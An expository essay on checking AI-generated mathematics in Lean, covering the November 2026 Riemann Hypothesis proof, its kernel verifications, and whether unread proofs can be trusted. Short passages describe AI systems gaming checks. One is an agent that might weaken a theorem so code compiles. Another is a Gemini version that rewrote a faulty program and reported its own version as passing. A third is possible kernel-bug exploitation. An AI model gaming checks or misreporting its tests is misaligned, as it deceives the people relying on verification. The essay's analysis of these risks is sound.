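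In one such case, from July 2026, a mathematician told Buzzard that an AI system had answered a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck's. In an ordinary group with four elements, combining four copies of any element gives the identity. Grothendieck had asked whether something similar holds for group schemes, which are geometric versions of groups, and the AI system had found a counterexample of order 4. In Xena's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, Buzzard writes that he checked the 1,076-line Lean version in under five minutes. He could do so because its main statement used only concepts from Mathlib.

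The Stacks Project has no single final theorem, and readers will want to use its thousands of results. Most of these results are about objects that the library itself has to define, so every definition that matters to a reader must be faithful. There are far too many of these definitions for one person to audit.

Later work also inherits any mistakes. Suppose a library is meant to define prime numbers but leaves out 2:

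```
def IsPrimeNumber (p : ℕ) : Prop :=
  p.Prime ∧ p ≠ 2          -- should be just p.Prime

theorem prime_is_odd (p : ℕ) (h : IsPrimeNumber p) : Odd p :=
  h.1.odd_of_ne_two h.2
```

The theorem is correct for this definition. Someone could cite it to prove that the sum of any two primes is even, which is false for 2 + 3. The new file would contain no mistake of its own, and every kernel would accept it. Comparator would accept it too if the trusted file imported the same library.

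In advanced mathematics, a single statement can depend on many definitions. Hartnett reports in *The Effort to Build the Mathematical Library of the Future* that Buzzard, Commelin and Patrick Massot had to combine more than 3,000 definitions to define the perfectoid space, which Scholze invented. If each of 3,000 definitions independently had a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all were right would be about 5%.

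This calculation is too pessimistic for a library that people use, because proving its theorems also tests its definitions, as with the sporadic groups. If the definition of a prime left out 2, nobody could prove that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor, since 4 would have none. The Stacks Project has thousands of connected results that can test its definitions this way. Carina Hong, Axiom Math's chief executive, told Mehta that the company wanted definitions that do not "fight with each other".

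But consistency between definitions and theorems is weaker evidence if the same AI system writes both. An agent that can't prove the theorem about prime factors might add the hypothesis that the number is odd. The code would then compile, with a wrong definition and a wrong theorem that are consistent with each other. *M2F* reduces this risk by writing all the statements first and keeping them fixed while it fills in the proofs. This prevents later changes but doesn't show that the original statements were faithful. Meta's slides list work with Lean experts on faithfulness and "anti-cheating" among the next steps for its 26 textbooks, which contain over 45,000 Lean declarations.

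### Code that is hard to reuse

Code that correctly proves a theorem can still be a poor library. About two weeks after the run, Anthropic asked Claude what would keep its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem out of Mathlib, and published the answer. Claude was assessing its own work for its developer, but the assessment is detailed and unflattering, and anyone can check its figures against the public code.

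Many of the results are less general than their names suggest. The versions of Mazur's, Ribet's and Wiles's theorems cover only the cases that this proof needs, and the project's documentation warns against citing them as the general theorems. Someone who builds on the project's version of "Ribet's theorem" may find that it does not apply to their problem.

The code also contains many duplicates. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files appear word for word in another proof file. About a fifth of the lines in those files are exact copies of declarations from elsewhere, and one basic lemma occurs in over 300 files. Much of this duplication arose because each agent proved its card in isolation, which let many agents work at once but meant that they often proved the same small facts again.

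Large, repetitive code takes a lot of work to maintain. When the project moved from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 with the matching version of Mathlib, 7,620 of the 29,511 proof files changed, and 5,672 needed individual repairs. A complete build takes almost six hours on a machine with 96 cores. The theorem stays proved in the version of Lean that checked it, but the code has to be kept up to date for people who want to use it with future versions of Mathlib.

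### Whether Mathlib should accept machine-written libraries

The case for large machine-written libraries is that a lack of definitions has held back formalization for decades. In May 2026, the company Logical Intelligence formalized an AI-generated counterexample to a conjecture of Erdős, but had to assume a deep theorem of number theory that nobody had yet formalized in Lean. A month later, Boris Alexeev used OpenAI's model Sol to produce a complete version without that assumption. Sol generated its 1.2 million lines in three weeks, while Mathlib had taken nine years to reach 2.3 million.

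Algebraic geometry has been an even larger gap, which Ashvin Swaminathan of Axiom Math calls a "huge black hole". If the company's library is faithful, mathematicians can state and check new results in the field without building the foundations first. Buzzard hopes the same methods will expose incomplete arguments in existing papers, including those that rely on results "known to the experts" but never written down properly. In a small example that supports this hope, he gave an AI formalization tool an AI-written text about group schemes, and the tool found a counterexample to one of the text's claims. He had missed the counterexample when reading the text.

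Mathlib's maintainers have practical reasons to be cautious. The Next Web reports that Buzzard, one of them, says reviewers are reluctant to look at AI-generated code because most submissions are poor. The library already has around 3,000 open proposals for changes, over 600 of them active in the review queue, and it doesn't accept reviews by AI systems. Contributors must disclose their use of language models. They must also understand everything an AI system wrote for them, which nobody could do for 13 million lines.

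Mathlib's maintainers also want each theorem to appear once, in its general form, with readable documentation. These standards slow the library's growth but make its definitions a useful reference for judging proofs written elsewhere. If the maintainers admitted millions of unreviewed lines, readers could no longer assume that a definition from Mathlib means what mathematicians expect.

Machine-written code can be stored elsewhere in the meantime. Reservoir lists Lean Pool, a collection of finished projects by people or AI systems. Most of the projects are independent of one another. The collection keeps their proofs available, but two projects may define the same object in different ways. Before anyone can combine their theorems, somebody has to prove that the definitions are equivalent.

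In its assessment, Claude suggests that people use the Fermat code as a reference for writing general versions for Mathlib. Buzzard's project already moves its own general results into Mathlib, and people review every change. This process takes much longer than 11 days, but it means that a person has read the definitions.

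## The Riemann Hypothesis proof of November 2026, check by check

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge posted a four-page note on his website saying he believed he had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude. Alpöge is a number theorist at Anthropic, whose shares had begun trading the day before. He released the proof only as Lean code. By the next afternoon, the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib had declared it correct.

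*The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap*, by GitHub user pengowray, reports 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports that volunteers found no comments and about 819,000 theorems and lemmas. That is nearly three times as many as Mathlib has. Only two files state the project's claims. `Statements.lean` defines four propositions, and `Main.lean` proves these and Mathlib's Riemann Hypothesis by citing theorems from the other 175,185 files.

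Many news reports also mentioned a written version of over 250,000 pages, which the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* described as a machine-generated draft. The figure comes from a footnote in Alpöge's note, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026): "I of course amused myself, and hit 250,000+ pages." According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge later apologized for the joke. The page count should therefore not be cited as the length of the proof. The line count is reliable because anyone can download the code and count the lines.

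### Is the statement the Riemann Hypothesis?

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities dated 21 November, is the main account of the checks. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed it. The statement answers the four questions that Buzzard had published nine days earlier.

The first question was easy to answer. The main theorem is `riemannHypothesis : RiemannHypothesis`, and the name after the colon refers to Mathlib's definition, with the conditions on *s* explained earlier. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted that definition. Loeffler and Stoll described it in 2025, before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof.

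Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ruled out an altered copy of Mathlib. He compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files and 378 from its dependencies with the official versions, and all were identical byte for byte.

Volunteers also combined the proof with an existing formalization to derive Robin's inequality, which mathematicians already knew to be equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis. It says that for every whole number *n* above 5,040, the sum of the divisors of *n* is less than

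*e*^γ · *n* · log log *n*

where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. At *n* = 5,040 the inequality fails, because the divisors add up to 19,344 and the limit is about 19,237. At *n* = 10,080 the sum is 39,312 and the limit is about 39,878, so it holds.

Deriving Robin's inequality from the formal statement tests that statement, because the inequality should not follow from a version that is too weak. The inequality is also much easier to read in Lean than the definition of the zeta function, so a reader who distrusts that definition can check the inequality instead. Maier reports that the combined result passed a full Comparator run. Comparator checks everything a theorem depends on, so the run also covered the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis.

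### Does the code compile?

Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is the most detailed public record. He compiled all 175,187 files with Lean 4.33.1 without errors, and the build finished at 16:43 UTC on the day of the release.

Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon University compiled the code next, according to a Quanta Magazine report summarized in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). By 21 November dozens of people had done so, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities, and their builds produced the same export file. Volunteers also built the project in a sandbox with no access to the network or the rest of the machine and got the same file, so the result did not depend on a download or on another file on one person's computer.

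Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so a Claude system helped test a proof that Claude had helped write. Other people can repeat the checks instead of relying on his log, which would be weak evidence on its own. He published the exported proof with checksums, short codes that change if a file changes, so they can confirm that they have the same file. The full procedure needs about 100 gigabytes of memory, and con-leche alone needs about 50.

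### Does it prove that statement?

Sutherland ran `#print axioms` on the five theorems in `Main.lean` and found only Lean's three standard axioms, so the proofs have no hidden gaps or added assumptions. Lean 4.33.1 still had the fault in compiled code that allowed Trail of Bits' false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but the same result shows that these proofs can't rely on it.

To check that the code had not changed the theorem's meaning, community members wrote the statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib. They then compared it with Alpöge's theorem using Comparator and the compare mode of con-leche, the Lean kernel with its own consistency proof. Both confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly Mathlib's statement.

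By 22 November the main proof had passed Comparator's comparison and axiom check, but the kernel stage was still running. Maier writes that Buzzard had said he was waiting for this run.

### Which kernels accepted the proof?

The exported proof is a file of about 62 gigabytes. Some programs checked this export, and others checked the compiled files one at a time. The table shows the results as of the morning of 22 November.

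| Checker | What it checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel, through leanchecker | Compiled files | Accepted all 175,187 |
| lean4lean | Compiled files | Accepted all 175,187, five of them only after Sutherland raised its step limit |
| nanoda | Full export | Accepted in about 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| con-leche | Full export | Accepted in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
| con-ron | Full export | Accepted |
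| Official kernel and its hardened "paranoid" version | Full export | Still running |

Sutherland's log also shows that the versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36.0 neither accepted nor rejected the proof, because it contains a kind of inductive type they did not support. In such a type, a constructor takes a function that returns members of the type being defined. A newer version of con-leche supports these types and accepted the proof.

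The official kernel took so long on the export because it uses only one thread. menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* reports that Sutherland's log still listed some full replays as in progress at 16:10 UTC on 22 November. This doesn't quite fit the previous day's joint statement, which included the official kernel among the programs that had checked the export. Someone else's run may have finished sooner, or the statement may refer to the check of the compiled files.

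It is unclear how the unfinished runs ended. A rejection would have been major news, and in December IBTimes Australia still described the proof as formally verified. The runs also had little left to establish, because the official kernel had already accepted every compiled file and three other kernels had accepted the export.

### The generalized claim

Alpöge also claimed the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a name that mathematicians use for several statements of different strength. His code proves the version for Dirichlet *L*-functions. These resemble the zeta function, but they multiply each term by the value of a Dirichlet character, a function χ on the whole numbers that repeats with some period *N* and respects multiplication. One character of period 4 gives the series

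*L*(*s*, χ) = 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …

Number theorists use this one to compare the primes that leave remainder 1 on division by 4 with those that leave remainder 3. The generalized hypothesis can be written in Lean like this:

```
def GRHForDirichlet : Prop :=
  ∀ (N : ℕ) [NeZero N] (χ : DirichletCharacter ℂ N) (s : ℂ),
    DirichletCharacter.LFunction χ s = 0 →  -- if s is a zero of L(s, χ)
    0 < s.re → s.re < 1 →                   -- with real part between 0 and 1,
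    s.re = 1 / 2                            -- then its real part is 1/2
```

The range has to exclude 0, because the statement would otherwise be false. For the character of period 2 that is 1 on odd numbers and 0 on even ones, the *L*-function equals (1 − 2⁻ˢ) ζ(*s*). The factor in brackets is zero at *s* = 2π*i*/log 2, which has real part 0.

The generalized theorems went through almost the same machine checks as the classical one. Sutherland's build, axiom check and kernel runs covered all five theorems, and con-leche matched all five to the statements in the separate file.

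But the joint statement certifies only the classical hypothesis. The generalized propositions come from Alpöge's own `Statements.lean`, although Mathlib supplies the definitions of Dirichlet characters and their *L*-functions. Anyone relying on the generalized result should therefore read those propositions first, which is quick compared with reading the proof.

The code does not cover Dedekind zeta functions, which belong to number systems larger than the rational numbers, or the much broader family of automorphic *L*-functions. Alpöge expects to extend the method, given more time. A paper that assumes the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis for either family still has an unproved assumption.

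### Does the paper match the code?

Torres points out that Alpöge, by publishing no paper, avoided the kind of mismatch that Hansen's team found in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. But Alpöge's note sketches the argument, and the sketch may not match the code.

According to the note, the proof derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 for a simpler relative of the Riemann Hypothesis. Stepanov used polynomials with zeros of high multiplicity, where many of their derivatives are also zero. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to a derivative. Alpöge credits Claude with the idea of using a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, instead of multiplicity. The chain needs about √*X* links to control a certain sum over the primes up to *X*.

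Alpöge warned in a footnote that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his description of them came from a machine-written summary and "might make zero sense". The GitHub user jae-63 has since tried to match the steps in the note with theorems in the code, by searching for names and reading parts of it. pengowray calls the result one reader's interpretation and marks some matches as weak. If the sketch were wrong, the theorem would still stand, but mathematicians who started from the sketch could spend months looking for an argument that the code does not contain.

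### Two other announcements on the same day

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted a 940-page draft proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo. Masullo had written it without AI, and the mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. Torres reports that Vakil released it a year earlier than planned. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people, using different AI models, had reported problems in the proof. thezvi writes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Masullo himself says the draft is far from ready.

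The AI models may have been wrong about some of the problems, and Masullo may be able to repair others, so experts have to examine each one. Alpöge's Lean proof doesn't settle whether Masullo's argument is correct. If the classical hypothesis is true, then so is Masullo's conclusion about it, but his argument could still be wrong.

Also on 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a result on the Navier–Stokes problem that Understanding AI describes as stronger than OpenAI's. In a post that day, Terence Tao discussed it as a singularity without an external force. If the proof holds, it answers the question most experts had wanted answered, which OpenAI's theorem left open. Tao described the written proof as readable but incomplete. He placed the Riemann proof at the opposite end of the readability scale because it existed only in Lean.

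### What could still be wrong

Understanding AI writes that Alpöge's proof could be wrong only if all the verification programs had unnoticed bugs at once. That is nearly right, if one accepts Mathlib's definition and the consistency of the underlying set theory. But the five kernels that accepted the proof are not fully independent, because lean4lean has much in common with the official kernel, as con-ron does with con-leche. A very cautious reader might also discount con-leche because Claude models wrote it, but could still rely on the official kernel and nanoda.

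A fault in lean4export, the program that wrote the export file, could mislead people only about the statement being proved, for example by garbling the definition of zeta in both files that Comparator compares. The exported file is itself a complete proof, so if its steps are valid and its final theorem is the Riemann Hypothesis, it does not matter how the file was produced. The checks of the compiled files did not use lean4export.

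The most plausible remaining error is therefore a false lemma somewhere in the middle of the project that a kernel bug let through. One false lemma that the main theorem needs would invalidate the proof, even if almost all of the 819,000 theorems and lemmas were sound, and nobody is likely to find such a lemma by reading. Maier notes that some of the code uses tactics that skip Lean's usual checks before the kernel, so the kernel is the only safeguard there. This is legitimate, but it makes agreement between different kernels more important, because a false lemma, deliberate or accidental, would have to get past all of them.

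Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to. This is reassuring but limited evidence, since a system that searches for proofs could also find a bug by accident.

People who know the software consider an error extremely unlikely. The Lean and Mathlib communities write that they have "full confidence" in the proof, and Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance that "anything is fishy here is approximately zero". These are expert judgments, not calculated probabilities. The evidence supports them best for the classical hypothesis, whose statement experts had reviewed before anyone had a proof.

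## Accepting a proof that nobody has understood

When the Lean and Mathlib communities vouched for the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, nobody could explain all of it. Alpöge himself said he had not mastered all of its mathematics. In Head Topics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*, Kontorovich said that a computer is far pickier than he is, so a proof that satisfies the computer will very probably satisfy him too, but that he did not understand this one yet. Mathematicians have seldom had to separate trusting a proof from understanding it, because somebody normally had to understand a proof before anybody could trust it.

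### Assurance, explanation and methods

A proof can assure people that a theorem is true, explain why, and supply methods for further work, but a kernel's acceptance of the proof provides only the assurance.

A proof that nobody has understood is still worth having. Many theorems in number theory begin with "if the Riemann Hypothesis is true". In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld proved, on that assumption, that the number of primes up to *x* differs from a standard estimate, li(*x*), by less than √*x* · log *x* / (8π) for every *x* from 2,657 upwards. There are 78,498 primes up to one million, the estimate is about 78,628, and the bound on the difference is about 550. Anyone who accepts Alpöge's code can now use this bound without assuming the hypothesis, even if they don't understand his proof.

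An explanation is harder to define, but an example helps. The first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², so 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. A proof by induction checks that adding the next odd number, 2*n* + 1, to *n*² gives (*n* + 1)². Lean would accept that calculation. A drawing shows where the odd numbers come from. To enlarge a square of *n* by *n* dots, one adds a row of *n*, a column of *n* and one dot in the corner, which makes 2*n* + 1 new dots.

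The history of algebra shows the value of methods. Niels Henrik Abel proved in 1824 that no formula built from arithmetic and roots solves every equation of degree five. Évariste Galois attached a group of symmetries to each equation and showed that this group determines whether the equation can be solved with such a formula. His theory explains why *x*⁵ − 2 = 0 can be solved this way and *x*⁵ − *x* − 1 = 0 cannot. Mathematicians now use groups throughout the subject. Abel's original proof, by contrast, has largely been forgotten, as *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out.

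In a 1999 essay, Yehuda Rav imagined a machine called PYTHIAGORA that could settle any properly stated mathematical problem. Church and Turing's work rules out such a machine, but the thought experiment shows what mathematicians would miss if they received only its answers. For Rav, most of a proof's value lies in its methods, constructions and connections to other problems, and the theorem is only a summary.

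### Whether people must be able to survey a proof

Ludwig Wittgenstein thought a proof had to be surveyable. In *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, Enayat (2026) explains that people must be able to reproduce a surveyable proof and recognise whether they have reproduced the same one, but that it need not be short or easy.

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem tested this idea. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Suppose some map needs five, and take the smallest such map. Appel and Haken listed well over a thousand arrangements of countries and showed that the map must contain at least one of them. A computer then confirmed that, for each arrangement, one can shrink the map and turn any four-colouring of the smaller map into one of the original. Since the original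 was the smallest map that needed five colours, the smaller map has a four-colouring, so the original has one too, which is a contradiction.

No mathematician could realistically read through all the cases the computer checked. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that this made the proof a new kind of proof. Mathematicians had to trust a program's output as scientists trust an experiment, he said, and accepting the theorem would change what they meant by "proof".

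His argument raises two worries, that the program may be wrong and that nobody learns from it why the theorem is true. Proof checkers have largely resolved the first worry. Appel and Haken wrote their program for a single theorem, whereas Gonthier's later formal proof relies on Rocq's kernel, which many people use and test. But the formal proof still works through a long list of cases, so it doesn't explain the theorem any better.

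Some results have also been useful even though their proofs are too long for anyone to check by hand. *When is a computer proof a proof?* (Paulson, 2023) gives the example of the proof that there is no projective plane of order 10. Such a plane would have 111 points and 111 lines, with 11 points on each line. Any two points would share exactly one line, and any two lines would meet in exactly one point. A huge computer search established in 1989 that none exists, and a SAT solver, a program for large logical puzzles, has since confirmed it. Paulson says the result has major implications for combinatorics, though he grants that people are "legitimately uneasy" about depending entirely on software.

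Both examples are easier to understand than the Riemann proof. A mathematician can explain why the cases in the four-colour proof cover every map and what the computer does with each one, so only the individual cases are too much for a person to read. With Alpöge's 17 million lines, people also don't know the overall plan of the proof, apart from a four-page sketch that may not match the code.

Mathematicians may accept a proof first and find its overall plan later. Heisuke Hironaka's 1964 proof that one can smooth out the singular points of certain geometric objects was so difficult that few mathematicians could follow it. The field accepted it anyway, and simplified versions now fit into a course on algebraic geometry.

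### What mathematicians want after the check

*Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) takes up a 1994 essay by William Thurston, who wrote that mathematicians are "not trying to meet some abstract production quota" of theorems. Thurston judged their work by whether it helps people understand mathematics. Tao divides the route from an open problem to that understanding into five stages. The last column of the table below applies them to the Riemann proof.

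| Stage | What has to happen | The Riemann proof by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | A person or an AI system finds a proof | Done |
| Verification | Somebody establishes that it is correct | Done in Lean |
| Exposition | Somebody writes it so that experts can follow it | Begun |
| Digestion | Mathematicians accept it and use its ideas in their own work | Barely begun |
| Canonical form | Textbooks present the result in its natural generality, with the best proof | Not begun |

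Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo began the exposition by releasing a draft guide to the methods within two days, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Tao considers the last stage the slowest and most valuable. AI systems also depend on it, since they learned from theories that people had spent centuries simplifying.

On 20 November Tao ranked that day's three announcements involving Alpöge from most to least "digested". In Torres's summary, a readable proof of blowup for the Euler equations came first, then the unforced Navier–Stokes proof, and last the Lean-only proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. The last proof had the strongest formal check, so this is not a ranking by certainty.

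AI-written explanations might speed up the later stages, but Tao finds that current systems dwell on trivial steps and rush the interesting ones. A smoother style could make this worse by hiding which steps are hard. When an author struggles with a step, the text usually shows it, perhaps in an unusually careful lemma or an apology, and readers learn where to slow down. Tao filled the margins of a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes, but working through such papers taught him how Bourgain thought.

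Tao also proposes, as a strict rule of thumb, that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, correct, expert-level talk about it. He would regard even a formally checked proof as incomplete if no human could properly explain it. By this rule, the Riemann proof is not ready for a journal. But applying the rule to releasing the code would be a mistake, because nobody outside Anthropic could have checked or studied the proof if Alpöge had kept it to himself.

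In a March 2026 interview quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Tao said that mathematicians prize the Riemann Hypothesis partly because they expect its proof to require new mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Solving the problem used to be good evidence that somebody had found these. Now a company can have the solution without anyone having read the code to learn what new mathematics it contains, if any.

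#### Objections to mass releases

Some mathematicians object to how AI companies release results. e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal* reports that after OpenAI posted its 722 manuscripts, the Association for Human Mathematics called the release a "demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. The Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin wept when he found that the manuscripts covered 16 problems he had worked on for years. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that less than a year earlier he had described AI as useful mainly for writing and transcription.

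The objection would apply even if every result were true. Tao predicts that proofs will pile up at each stage faster than people can take them to the next one. If an expert needed a month to understand and write up each manuscript, 722 manuscripts would take about 60 years of work. A boycott would not make the existing manuscripts clearer, but it would be reasonable to ask the companies to explain more of what they release, since volunteers otherwise have to do that work.

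#### A checked proof as a starting point

Others think people will still understand OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, but after it exists instead of before. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) reports this view from Scott Armstrong, who shares it with Gowers. Armstrong expected this to take some weeks. Within nine days, three mathematicians did learn enough to prove that the method needs an external force. But mathematicians were still trying to follow the full proof two months after its release, so Armstrong's estimate was probably too optimistic.

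Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London thinks a joint effort could produce a readable version of the Riemann proof in under 10,000 pages, perhaps under 1,000, according to Head Topics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*. Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* reports that Brian Conrey, a specialist on the hypothesis, told AFP he expects simpler ways to prove it. A checked proof helps the search for these because mathematicians can study it for years without fearing that the whole argument will turn out to be wrong.

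Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that people who value mathematical truth for its own sake should welcome truths they can't understand. His position is consistent, but it does little to help decide which of a million checked theorems deserve attention.

### How the Clay Institute has responded

The Clay Mathematics Institute's prize rules require something close to Tao's later stages. A solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians around the world must accept it. According to Head Topics' *クレイ数学研究所、リーマン予想の解決を認め進行中問題へ移行*, the publication is normally a refereed international journal, but the institute's directors may accept another outlet if their scientific advisers recommend it. The directors can also convene a committee of experts.

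On 22 November the institute's website still listed the Riemann Hypothesis as "Unsolved". Head Topics reports that the institute has since moved the problem to "Active problems", which is not official recognition of a solution. The Head Topics report may be unreliable, because it summarizes another site's article and wrongly credits the proof to Michael Atiyah.

The institute's president, Martin Bridson, has called the announcement historic and warned that the road to "real understanding will be long and difficult". IBTimes Australia quotes him as saying that the rules date from "a pre-AI era" and reports that the institute has not decided whether to award Alpöge the prize. Even if the institute accepted the Lean release as a publication, it could not award the prize before late November 2028 because of the waiting period.

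### The Yang–Mills claim

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The Millennium problem about it is to prove that the theory exists as a rigorous mathematical object and that it has a mass gap, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the theory exists, but not a proof of the mass gap.

The announcement, quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), dates the written proof to 9 September and the completed Lean version to 16 October. OpenAI gave both to five physicists led by David Gross instead of publishing them. The physicists wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before they released it. A group of mathematicians whom OpenAI had chosen to advise it on such releases called for immediate publication. For two weeks, outsiders could not run a kernel on the code or even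 read the formal statement, so the Lean proof gave them no independent reason to believe the claim.

On 10 November the committee declared itself satisfied and published about a million lines of Lean. Its members had compared the formal statement with the problem, but said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They released the written proof later that month, after criticism of the secrecy.

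After the code was published, the dispute moved to the statement it proved. Peter Woit of Columbia University objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI proved only "weak existence", which the official description of the problem excludes unless the solver also establishes properties of the resulting theory. For comparison, the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … has no limit, but taking every other term gives a sequence whose limit is 0 or 1, depending on the starting term. A similar argument can show that some selection of approximations to Yang–Mills theory has a limit, without showing that the limit is unique or has the expected properties.

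Woit fiercely criticizes OpenAI's publicity, but the sentence he quotes from the official description is clear. Edward Witten, who wrote the description with the committee member Arthur Jaffe, calls the result a "very important milestone". Both judgments can be right, because a theorem can be important without solving half of the prize problem.

### When a checker can stand in for understanding

A person can trust a result from a more capable system without understanding how the system reached it, but this depends on three conditions:

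- **An exact claim.** Somebody has to state the claim precisely enough for a program to test a proof of it.
- **An open proof.** The system has to produce a complete proof that other people can obtain and check.
- **A simple verifier.** The program that checks the proof has to be far simpler than the system that found it, or people will have as much trouble trusting the verifier as the system.

The Riemann proof meets all three unusually well. The Yang–Mills proof lacked an open proof at first, and people still disagree about its claim.

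#### Software

Companies already use proofs to check software and chips. e15 reports that Intel took up the method after a 1994 fault in its Pentium processors cost it half a billion dollars. A program is a precise object, and the same kernels can check proofs about it. The difficulty is to state what the program should do, which is called its specification. Suppose somebody asks an AI system for a program that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies only that the output must be in increasing order:

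```
def badSort (l : List ℕ) : List ℕ := []

theorem badSort_sorted (l : List ℕ) :
    (badSort l).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) :=
  List.Pairwise.nil
```

The program throws the numbers away and returns an empty list, which is sorted because it has no entries. The proof is valid, but the specification should also have required the output to contain the same numbers as the input.

Experts make less obvious mistakes of this kind. In 2009 a large project proved that the L4 microkernel, the small core of an operating system, met its design specification. Trinity College Dublin's *Formal vs informal proof* notes that the work uncovered errors in the code and also in the specification, because the designers had left assumptions unstated. Mathematicians can reuse a vetted statement of the Riemann Hypothesis for decades, but most programs need a new specification, which often changes with the program.

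In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs* (2026), the formal methods engineers Quinn Dougherty and Max von Hippel describe another gap, which can open when an AI system translates a program for a proof assistant. Most software is written in languages such as Python and needs this translation, but the AI system may simplify the program along the way. When Dougherty and von Hippel asked an early version of Gemini to test a deliberately faulty sorting program, it rewrote the program correctly, tested its own version and reported success.

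Someone also has to decide how much of the machine the proof covers. A proof about a program may assume that memory keeps whatever the program stores there. In the Rowhammer attack, another program reads the same rows of memory so often that bits change in neighbouring rows. The proof about the original program remains valid, but the chip no longer satisfies the proof's assumption. A proof could cover the chip too, but its specification would be much longer and harder to check.

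Dougherty and von Hippel still work on this approach, and believe that better specifications, hardened kernels and stronger AI provers can make it succeed. A commenter on their post defends it by arguing that proof assistants are much closer to withstanding deliberate attacks than other systems, and that Lean's weaknesses come from a lack of effort rather than a fundamental difficulty. The development of Comparator and the newer kernels supports this defence of the verifier, which leaves the specification as the larger problem.

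#### The physical world

Some AI safety researchers hope to extend formal guarantees to what AI systems do in the physical world. They propose to write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, specify which outcomes are unacceptable, and prove that the system avoids them in the model.

A hypothetical controller must keep a nuclear reactor below 320 degrees. It reads the temperature every 5 seconds and shuts the reactor down if the reading is above 300. In the model used for the proof, the temperature rises by at most 2 degrees per second and stops rising at shutdown. The last reading before the one that triggers the shutdown was at most 300, so the temperature can't exceed 300 + 5 × 2 = 310, and the controller is provably safe. If a real reactor can heat up by 5 degrees per second, it may reach 325 before the shutdown. The proof would contain no error, but its model would be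 wrong.

Defenders of formal guarantees can partly answer this by proving safety for a wide range of conditions. If the model allows the temperature to rise by up to 3 degrees per second, the maximum becomes 315 and the proof still works. But at 4 degrees per second the temperature can reach 320, and if the model puts no limit on the rate, nobody can prove the controller safe. The designers therefore have to choose a limit that covers the rates that actually occur but is still low enough to permit a proof.

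The same problem affects physical theories. Vishnu Jejjala, a physicist at the University of the Witwatersrand, says in Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim* that AI could prove the Yang–Mills result because the theory was known and the target was written down. For quantum gravity, physicists have not agreed on what they would need to prove. OpenAI described one of its constructions as a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the accepted theory of particles. Woit replies in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that it has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to give particles mass. A kernel could confirm every theorem about such a construction, but physicists would still have to compare the construction's predictions with experiments.
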